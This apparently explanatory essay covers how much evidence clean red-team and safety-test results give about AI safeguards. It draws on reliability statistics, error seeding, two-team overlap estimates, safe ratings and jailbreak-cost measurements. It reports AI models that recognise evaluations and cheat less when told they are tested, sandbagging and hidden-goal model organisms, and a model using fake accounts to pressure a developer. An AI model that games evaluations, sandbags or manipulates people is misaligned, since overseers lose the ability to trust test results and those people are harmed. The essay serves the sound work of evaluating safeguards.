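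Unlike a baggage scanner, an AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, which means that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every trial in that test will be clean for the same reason, and running more trials that it recognises would add almost no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

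Red teams partly avoid the problem of random inputs, because they search for failures as attackers do. Relying on a clean result from a red team instead means assuming that the team searched at least as well as attackers will, in which case it would probably have found any hole they could find. The result itself can't establish this, so the reader has to judge it from the team's skill, access and time. That judgement becomes less reliable as attackers improve.

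### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers who build flight-control software faced the limits of failure-free test results decades before anyone tested chatbots. Airliners need software that almost never fails, and regulators and manufacturers want evidence of this before the planes carry passengers.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), calculates how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for a failure to 114 years, but according to the paper, the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

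Running the tests faster than real time helps only in special cases. If a system received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 1.3 years. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior information should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running that long again, but a poor chance of running much longer. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and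 a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

An engineer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The engineer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs only if they have a scientific foundation, and much of their paper explains how hard it is to find one.

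Finding and fixing bugs doesn't remove the difficulty. In one set of test data, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and each later one takes longer to find and matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

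According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety level, while another part recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Sending a request to an AI model costs far less than testing an aircraft, so developers may be able to run a million trials. When they test AI safeguards, choosing the right inputs is therefore often harder than running enough of them.

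### Estimating what the search has missed

A test can be informative even when nothing fails. If the last thousand attempts kept producing new kinds of behaviour, the team has probably not seen everything the system can do. If they produced only familiar kinds, more of the same testing may reveal little that is new.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) turned this idea into an estimate using a method from ecology. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't seen. The classic answer, the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of insects caught.

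For example, suppose a team makes 1,000 random attempts on a system and sorts the responses into kinds of behaviour, and 12 of the kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt will produce a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. To see why, suppose the team picks one of the 1,000 attempts at random. There is a 1.2% chance that it is one of the 12 whose kind of behaviour appeared in none of the other 999.

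Böhme applied this to *fuzzing*, in which a program runs software on huge numbers of machine-made inputs to see whether any cause a crash. The target was a library that reads image files, and each "species" was a path through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, nothing had crashed, and the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million.

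Any undiscovered crash would involve a new path, so this estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one. The rule of three gives a much lower limit, about one in 20 million after the first 12 hours, but it is valid only if every input has the same chance of causing a crash. That assumption fails for modern fuzzers because they keep the inputs that reached new code and make variations on them, so they become better at finding a given error over time.

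This adaptation can mislead the species estimate too. Böhme's 2018 paper reported that the estimate still performed reasonably well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially understate the remaining risk when the search adapts. An engineer who relied on them might stop far too early, because the campaign could need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The 2021 paper also proposed new estimators that allow for adaptation.

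The estimate can also be much too high. Software often runs many pieces of code together, so one unusual input can reach hundreds of them for the first time. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which a single input raises the number of pieces reached only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives a probability of about 10, which is impossible. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the older method's.

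This version of the estimate suits red-teaming, where one campaign may find several holes. Suppose 40 independent campaigns find ten different holes. Six of those holes are each found by only one campaign, and no campaign finds more than one of those six. The estimated chance that another campaign would find a new hole is 6/40, or 15%. Even if the developer fixes all ten holes, the buyer should expect more. If at least two campaigns had found each hole, the estimate would be zero, which would be encouraging but would not prove that no other holes exist.

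*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that the same formula describes customers' experience when customers supply the inputs, but a machine's random choices when a fuzzer does. The paper proposes using the estimate to decide when to release software after testing it with real users. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although the paper describes it as an upper bound. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate fell below the true figure in almost half of the samples.

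A developer who wants a firmer guarantee also has to avoid stopping the test when the bound is low by chance. An ordinary 95% bound, if checked after every trial, has many chances to fall below the true failure rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure that holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so developers can check it as often as they like and stop when it is low enough. The bound works for tasks drawn from the system's intended use. The paper extends it to tasks drawn from elsewhere when testers know how the two differ, but nobody knows in advance how attackers' tasks will differ from intended use.

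### Evidence from outside the test

Since testing can't rule out rare or deliberately chosen failures by itself, a safeguard's owner may need other kinds of evidence.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. But a proof may contain mistakes. A more basic limitation, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. Böhme gives an example from July 2017, when a thief stole $31 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Experts had formally verified that the protocol was cryptographically sound, but the thief exploited a flaw in the software that implemented it.

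A proof also requires an exact statement of what must never happen. Engineers can define "no user can read another user's file" exactly. "The chatbot never gives useful help with banned chemicals" is much harder to define, because whether an answer helps depends on the chemistry and on what the reader already knows. Proof is therefore more promising for the simple parts of a safeguard, such as the code that checks a user's permissions, than for a language model's judgement.

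Another approach is to remove the dangerous capability. If a chatbot knows nothing about making banned chemicals, getting past its filter does not help an attacker make them. Developers must then show that the capability is absent, and a test that fails to find it is also inconclusive, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may recover the missing knowledge from documents a user provides. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

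Littlewood and Strigini show that a vendor's record with earlier products can establish little about a new one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in a row, the new product still has an estimated one in ten chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones. Combining such a record with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either would alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement isn't dramatic.

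Limiting access reduces the number of people who can look for holes, though it doesn't close any. If each attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the attackers work independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. With ten attackers, it is 1%. The owner has to check that the limit works, since an outsider may steal an approved user's password, and an approved user may be an attacker. If somebody copies the model and runs it elsewhere, the owner no longer controls who can use it or how many times they can try to get through.

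## Checking that the red team could have found a hole

A clean result is worth little unless the team would probably have found a hole if one existed. The commissioner can check this by giving the team a system with a known hole, by planting flaws for the team to find, or by hiring a second team and comparing the findings. These checks are less reliable if the people or the model being tested can tell it's a test.

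### Positive controls

The value of a clean campaign depends on two probabilities. Let q1 be the chance that the team reports a failure when the system is bad, and q0 the chance that it reports one when the system is acceptable. A clean campaign has probability 1 − q1 on a bad system and 1 − q0 on an acceptable one, so it divides the odds that the system is bad by (1 − q0)/(1 − q1). Kaur reports the base-2 logarithm of this ratio in *bits*, each of which halves the odds.

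Suppose q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1. One clean campaign then divides the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If a bad model failed on one harmful request in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, a fixed list of such requests would need about 4,400 items to provide as much evidence.

Now suppose q1 is still 0.9 but q0 is 0.85. A clean campaign then divides the odds by only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which is about 0.6 bits of evidence. Five such campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than a single campaign in the previous example. Both teams get past nine bad systems in ten, so a report that gave only that figure would make them look equally good.

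The table adds some other values. They illustrate the formula and don't describe any real team.

| q1 (bad system) | q0 (acceptable system) | One clean campaign divides the odds by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.85 |

A team might report a failure in an acceptable system because its judge makes mistakes, or because even acceptable systems have minor holes. If any harmful answer counts as a failure, a very good team may have a q0 close to 1. The commissioner can lower q0 by counting only failures that matter. For the chemistry filter, requiring three correct answers within 40 hours would exclude many slips that a looser rule would count.

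To measure q1, the team has to attack a positive control. The vendor of the chemistry filter could supply an older version with a hole that it has since repaired. The organisers would give some testers the old version and others the new one, without saying which was which, and count how many campaigns against the old version succeeded. Switching the filter off would make a poor control because anybody could then get the answers, and q1 would come out close to 1 even for a team that couldn't find a difficult hole.

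A handful of successes can't establish a high q1. If five separate campaigns against the control all succeed, the 95% lower bound on q1 is still only 55%. With q1 at 55% and q0 at 10%, a clean campaign only halves the odds. Ten successes out of ten would raise the lower bound to 74%.

Measuring q0 is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. Where no such system can be found, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q0, which gives a lower bound on the evidence.

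According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against these models. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a clean result at all without that figure. This claim is slightly too strict, since a team's record against similar systems gives a rough idea of q1, but the commissioner should still ask for the success rate.

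### Planted flaws

Software engineers have long checked their testers by *error seeding*, which means secretly adding errors to a program and counting how many the testers find. Suppose the engineers add 20 errors, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If the testers find real errors at the same 75% rate as planted ones, the program had 30/0.75 = 40 real errors, 10 of which they missed.

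Seeding also helps when the testers find no real errors. If they find 15 of the 20 planted errors, a real error of similar difficulty would have had about a 25% chance of escaping them. For a safeguard, the engineers should plant the flaws in a copy so that nobody can use them against the real one.

All this depends on planted flaws being about as hard to find as real ones. Airports have tested that assumption on a large scale. Many of them use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The machine records whether the screener reports the item and immediately shows the screener whether it was planted.

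In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. A one-standard-deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on planted images went with nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item.

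But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. So a screener who finds 90% of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible artefact, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the machine added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

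Familiarity with the test pictures may also have raised hit rates. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners saw pictures from two libraries of about 1,000 each, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from recognising old pictures. They recommend replacing the easy pictures when the average approaches 90%, because by then the scores no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

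Planting flaws in a safeguard is a good way to compare red teams, but a team will probably find a larger share of the planted flaws than of the real holes. Whoever commissions the tests also needs to replace the flaws once testers have seen them.

Researchers have run similar exercises with AI models, training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking other people to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Samuel Marks and others published in 2025. Four teams examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found its hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, running from 19% to 99%.

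AI investigators can repeat the exercise many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one examine the same model, and it found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and further training had made it less likely to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best added tool raised this to 58.0%, while another lowered it to 22.3% because the investigator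 followed false leads the tool produced.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations, and they used two methods of training the models not to confess. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest, for the same 14 behaviours. A team that measured its q1 on only one kind of planted flaw could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

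The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, so today's detection rates are probably higher. The difference in rates between kinds of planted flaw is more likely to persist. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often such a model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning and how often an investigator found that bias through conversation alone. A flaw that the model talks about openly is therefore an easy control.

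Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the brief, narrow training used to plant a flaw may leave clearer traces than gradual development would. They recommend testing on flaws planted by several methods, since nobody yet knows which method produces flaws most like those in future models.

Most of these exercises measure how often investigators find a flaw that exists, and reveal little about false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) covers both. One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability, and another group had to identify those two. A password restored the two models' full performance, so the organisers could prove which answers were right. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, talking to the models was not enough to identify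 the sandbaggers. Because the investigators could falsely accuse the other three models, the exercise also tested q0, the rate of false accusations, though three models are too few to estimate it well.

### Comparing two teams

A commissioner can also estimate how many holes remain without planting any. Suppose a system has N holes, one team finds n1 of them, another finds n2, and m holes appear in both reports. If the second team's chance of finding a hole doesn't depend on whether the first team found it, the second team should find about the same fraction of the first team's holes as of all N holes. That means m/n1 ≈ n2/N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 / m. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

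For example, suppose the first team finds 12 holes and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it has probably found about half of all the holes. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 in total. Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. One fewer shared hole would raise it to 24, and one more would lower it to about 17. The estimate also depends on how someone decides that two findings are the same hole, and matching them too readily lowers it. The commissioner should settle the matching rule before seeing either report.

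A bigger problem is that teams are rarely independent. Testers who read the same papers and use the same tools tend to find the same holes, which raises m and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the system in the example also has 40 holes of a kind that neither team thought to look for. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the formula would still give 20, but the true total would be 60.

The estimate can be too low even if the teams have nothing in common, because some holes are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 holes, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each team finds 12 holes, nine easy and three hard, and their lists overlap by 8.4 holes. The formula then gives 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17 holes instead of 40.

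Teams with very different specialities can instead make the estimate too high. If one team looks mainly at the chatbot's answers and the other mainly at the account system, they will find few of the same holes. If they find none in common, the formula requires dividing by zero. An overestimate is usually the safer mistake because it leads the commissioner to keep looking, so it is better to hire teams with different backgrounds and keep them from exchanging notes until both have reported.

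The formula can't be used when both teams report clean results, because every count is then zero. But the commissioner can use a positive control to find out how much the second clean result adds. Suppose the control has 20 known holes, and one team finds 12 and the other 10. If their findings were independent, both teams would find about six of the same holes, and together they would miss about four. If both find nine of the same holes instead, together they have found only 13 and missed seven. This overlap suggests that the second team's clean result on the real system adds less than an independent team's would.

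### When the guards know the attack is coming

Even a team that is good at finding holes may get a misleading result if the safeguard works better during the test than at other times.

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. In *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

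The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that, as far back as the mid-1980s, guards had learned in advance which building and wall the attackers would target. Others said that managers had substituted better-prepared guards for those due to take part. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied taking part. The company that supplied the guards also helped plan the tests, and the inspectors asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both.

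Another test was compromised at Y-12 in 2012. After a break-in on 28 July, the department ordered an inspection that included a test of the guards' knowledge and skills. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined how the test leaked before the guards took it. According to the news report *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, officials had emailed it to the site's main contractor without specific instructions to keep it secret. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid". The employees said they hadn't noticed the heading that identified it as a test key.

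The manager became suspicious in 2003 only because simulations had predicted how the tests would go. Without those predictions, four wins out of four would have looked like good news. Whoever commissions a red team can ask for similar predictions before it starts, and investigate if the safeguard does much better than anyone predicted.

Machines can also detect tests. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result.

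### When an AI model recognises the test

AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to program to detect one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

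A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates the question of whether a model suspects a test from whether that suspicion changes its behavior. The post quotes Anthropic's figures for its Mythos 5.2 model, which come from tools that examine the model's internals. In 43% of audit transcripts, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

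One way to check is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% figure would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats on that task without the added sentence by a factor of about five.

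This makes improvements hard to interpret. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer during a UK AISI test, newer models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or recognized that they were being tested.

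Kaur points out that a positive control will also give too high a value for q1 if the real target recognises the test and the control doesn't. Suppose q1 is 0.9 on the control and q0 is 0.1. If the target recognises 80% of campaigns and behaves well in them, so that the team reports a failure in only 10% of those, the real q1 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A clean campaign then divides the odds of a hole by about 1.2, but the commissioner believes it divides them by 9. A better control would be a model that has a known flaw and also behaves well when it recognises a test.

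The problem is more serious for tests of a model's own conduct than for tests of a separate filter. A test of conduct is meant to show what the model would choose to do in a real situation, such as whether it would cheat when it thought nobody was checking. If the model believes it is being tested, the tester is no longer studying that situation. A filter like the one on the chemistry chatbot only decides whether to block a piece of text. If it receives the same text from a tester and an attacker, and nothing else that affects its decision, it should treat both the same way, whatever the chatbot behind it has concluded about whether it is being tested.

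Signs of a test can still affect the filter's results. If the filter checks the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot refuses more often when it detects such signs, few dangerous answers will reach the filter and the test will hardly exercise it. Testers can avoid this by feeding the filter stored examples of answers it should block. A filter that is a language model might also respond to features that occur only in tests, so the examples should resemble real traffic.

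A model's recognition that it is being tested mainly weakens results where the red team found no hole. If a red team gets usable answers about banned chemicals from a model that suspects a test, it has still found a hole, because the same answers would be just as useful to an attacker.

Developers can try to make tests of conduct harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model would encounter in real use. Their realism score, which measures how hard it is to tell audit transcripts from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly. The models may have behaved the same way in either setting, or the more realistic audits may still have been too easy to recognise.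 Developers can help to distinguish these explanations by comparing audit results with the model's conduct in real use, as researchers did when they measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars on the road.

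## Measuring the time and money it takes to break a safeguard

Some people who test AI models now report a safeguard's *cost to break*, which is the expert time or money needed to find a hole of a stated kind. A buyer can use this figure even when the safeguard certainly has a hole. People who buy safes use a similar figure, choosing a safe by how long it should hold out, because a burglar with the right tools and enough time can open any safe.

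### Ratings for safes

In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) explains that safes differ in how long a break-in should take, what resources it needs and what evidence it leaves. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), a US standard, sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TRTL-60X6. TL stands for tools and TR for torches, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist attack. X6 means that testers attack the body as well as the door.

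To earn a TL-15 rating, a safe has to withstand two testers with hand tools, drills and similar equipment for 15 minutes. The clock runs only while they are working on the safe, so the whole test can take hours. The TL-30 test is nearly identical but allows 30 minutes of working time, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide* from the vendor American Security Safes. Tests of home gun safes are much easier. In the lowest-level test described in UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, one technician attacks the safe for five minutes with common hand tools.

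The same container can have several ratings, depending on whether the attacker minds leaving evidence. DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets* gives these for two classes of cabinet approved for the US government:

| Kind of entry | Evidence left | Class 5 cabinet | Class 6 cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Obvious | 10 man-minutes | No requirement |
| Covert | Visible only to an expert inspector | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes |
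| Surreptitious | None | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours |

A Class 6 cabinet suits an owner who worries more about a spy secretly copying a file than about a thief wrecking the cabinet to take it. Regulators can write minimum resistance times into law. The 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* required safes for the most tightly controlled drugs to resist forced entry for ten man-minutes (two people working for five minutes, for example) and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours.

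Ten or 15 minutes can be enough, because a safe only has to hold until somebody responds to the alarm. The test conditions also favour the attacker. Blaze reports that a government container rated at zero minutes against forced entry can take an hour or longer to open in the field.

Blaze recommends the ratings mainly for comparing one safe with another. He warns against treating a rating as a guaranteed minimum, because somebody may invent a tool that cuts the time. The rating isn't a useful maximum either, since few burglars will work under conditions as good as the laboratory's.

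### Effort in place of time

Engineers measure a machine's reliability by its chance of running for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed a similar measure for computer security, but with the attacker's effort in place of time, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Effort would cover money, hours, experience and ability, including anything the attacker learned beforehand by practising on a different system.

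The *security function* R(e) = P(E > e) is the chance that the system withstands an attack using effort e, where E is the effort needed for the next breach. The vendor's claim about the chemistry filter concerns one point on this curve, at 40 hours of a novice's time. A buyer should ask for more of the curve, because an average can mislead. Suppose half of all attackers need one hour to break one filter and the other half need 199 hours, while every attacker needs 100 hours to break a second filter. Both filters average 100 hours. If every attacker gives up after ten hours, the first filter fails against half of them and the second against none.

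The *hazard rate* is the chance that the next small amount of effort succeeds, divided by that amount, given that all earlier effort has failed. It is constant in the simplest reliability models, but it can rise as an attacker learns from failures. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses passwords at random without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a one in 1,000 chance. After 900 failures, the next has a one in 100 chance. The attacker could sell the list of 900 wrong passwords, since it would save a buyer most of the work.

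Learning can also lower the hazard rate if attackers have already tried all their good ideas. Littlewood and colleagues left such questions to experiment. They suggested starting with systems of modest security so that researchers could observe a reasonable number of breaches. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed up with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and rewards.

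Effort is hard to measure on a single scale. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* suggests that it includes the attacker's education, skill and experience, but nobody knows how many weeks of work a year of training is worth. Attackers can also spend effort all at once, for example by offering a bribe. The AI measurements so far avoid the problem by counting only an expert's hours or only a program's running costs.

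Even with a perfect security function, an owner couldn't work out how likely a breach is this year. The likelihood also depends on how much effort attackers will put in over the year, which Littlewood and colleagues left out because it varies so much between environments.

### Hours and dollars for AI models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long experts take to break safeguards. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some took much longer to find than others. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. An expert red-teamer took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that worked on requests related to biological misuse in the first system, and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

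In the first test, the experts found and used a weakness that was already public, while in the second they had to develop a new jailbreak. The ratio therefore partly reflects whether the developer had closed a known hole. Closing one is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

The institute gives only one time for each system, and luck affects how long a search takes. Suppose the hazard rate were constant and the true average were seven hours. One search in 20 would finish within 22 minutes, and one in 20 would take more than 21 hours. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two systems. If both had the same average, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only about one of every 41 pairs of searches.

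The comparison also can't be extended to AI models in general. The institute chose a domain that developers defend unusually well, and it usually found jailbreaks much faster in other domains. Basic, widely available techniques broke the safeguards of some recent systems. Systems with freely downloadable weights were especially hard to protect, because users can disable the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

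The institute measured only whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. It expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures the money needed to break a safeguard. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models under identical conditions. Its program sent several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other dangers. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same program would have to spend to find a universal attack.

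| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain tested, $24 in the weakest domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is about 240 times the $58 one. Every model faced the same attacks, so this gap is better evidence of a difference between products than two developers' separate reports would be. But the last two figures come from clean results and apply only to the kinds of attack the program could produce. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and deliberately held back some attacks.

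The dollar figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, people with jailbreaking expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figures also measure the cost of finding an attack with this program, not the black-market price, which might be much higher or lower.

Gray Swan's tracker, which measures the chance that one attempt will break a safeguard, has newer results. In November 2026, it listed scores of 5.7% and 1.4% for two models on chemical misuse. Nobody can convert these percentages into FAR.AI's dollar figures or the institute's hour figures, because one successful attempt isn't a universal jailbreak. According to GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

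### Turning cost into risk

Increasing the time and money it takes to break a safeguard only helps if it stops people. Suppose 1,000 people a year want a chatbot's help with a serious crime, and each has a limit on what they would spend to get past its safeguards. The numbers below are invented. The last column is the number of attackers multiplied by how much the chatbot raises their chance of success.

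| Most they would spend | Attackers | Chance of success with the chatbot | Chance without it | Extra crimes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 700 | Can't afford it | 0% | 0 |
| $100 to $999 | 200 | 1% | 0% | 2.0 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 80 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 18 | 10% | 5% | 0.9 |
| $100,000 or more | 2 | 50% | 45% | 0.1 |

If a jailbreak costs $100, 300 people can afford it, and the chatbot adds 4.2 crimes a year. If the developer raises the cost to $10,000, only 20 people can afford it, so the safeguard stops 93% of the attackers. Extra crimes fall to 1.0 a year, a reduction of 76%. The reduction in crimes is the percentage that matters, and it is smaller because the remaining attackers are more capable than the ones who gave up.

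The result depends heavily on how many attackers are in each group. If nobody had a budget between $100 and $10,000, raising the cost would stop no one. Commissioners rarely have good data on attackers' budgets, so they should try several plausible distributions and see whether the decision changes.

The example also assumes that attackers can't switch to another model. FAR.AI expects someone refused by one model to try several others. If a rival chatbot that is just as useful for the crime costs $58 to break, all 280 people could use it instead, and the total number of crimes might not fall. A regulator should therefore look at whichever suitable model available to attackers is cheapest to break.

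### Safety cases

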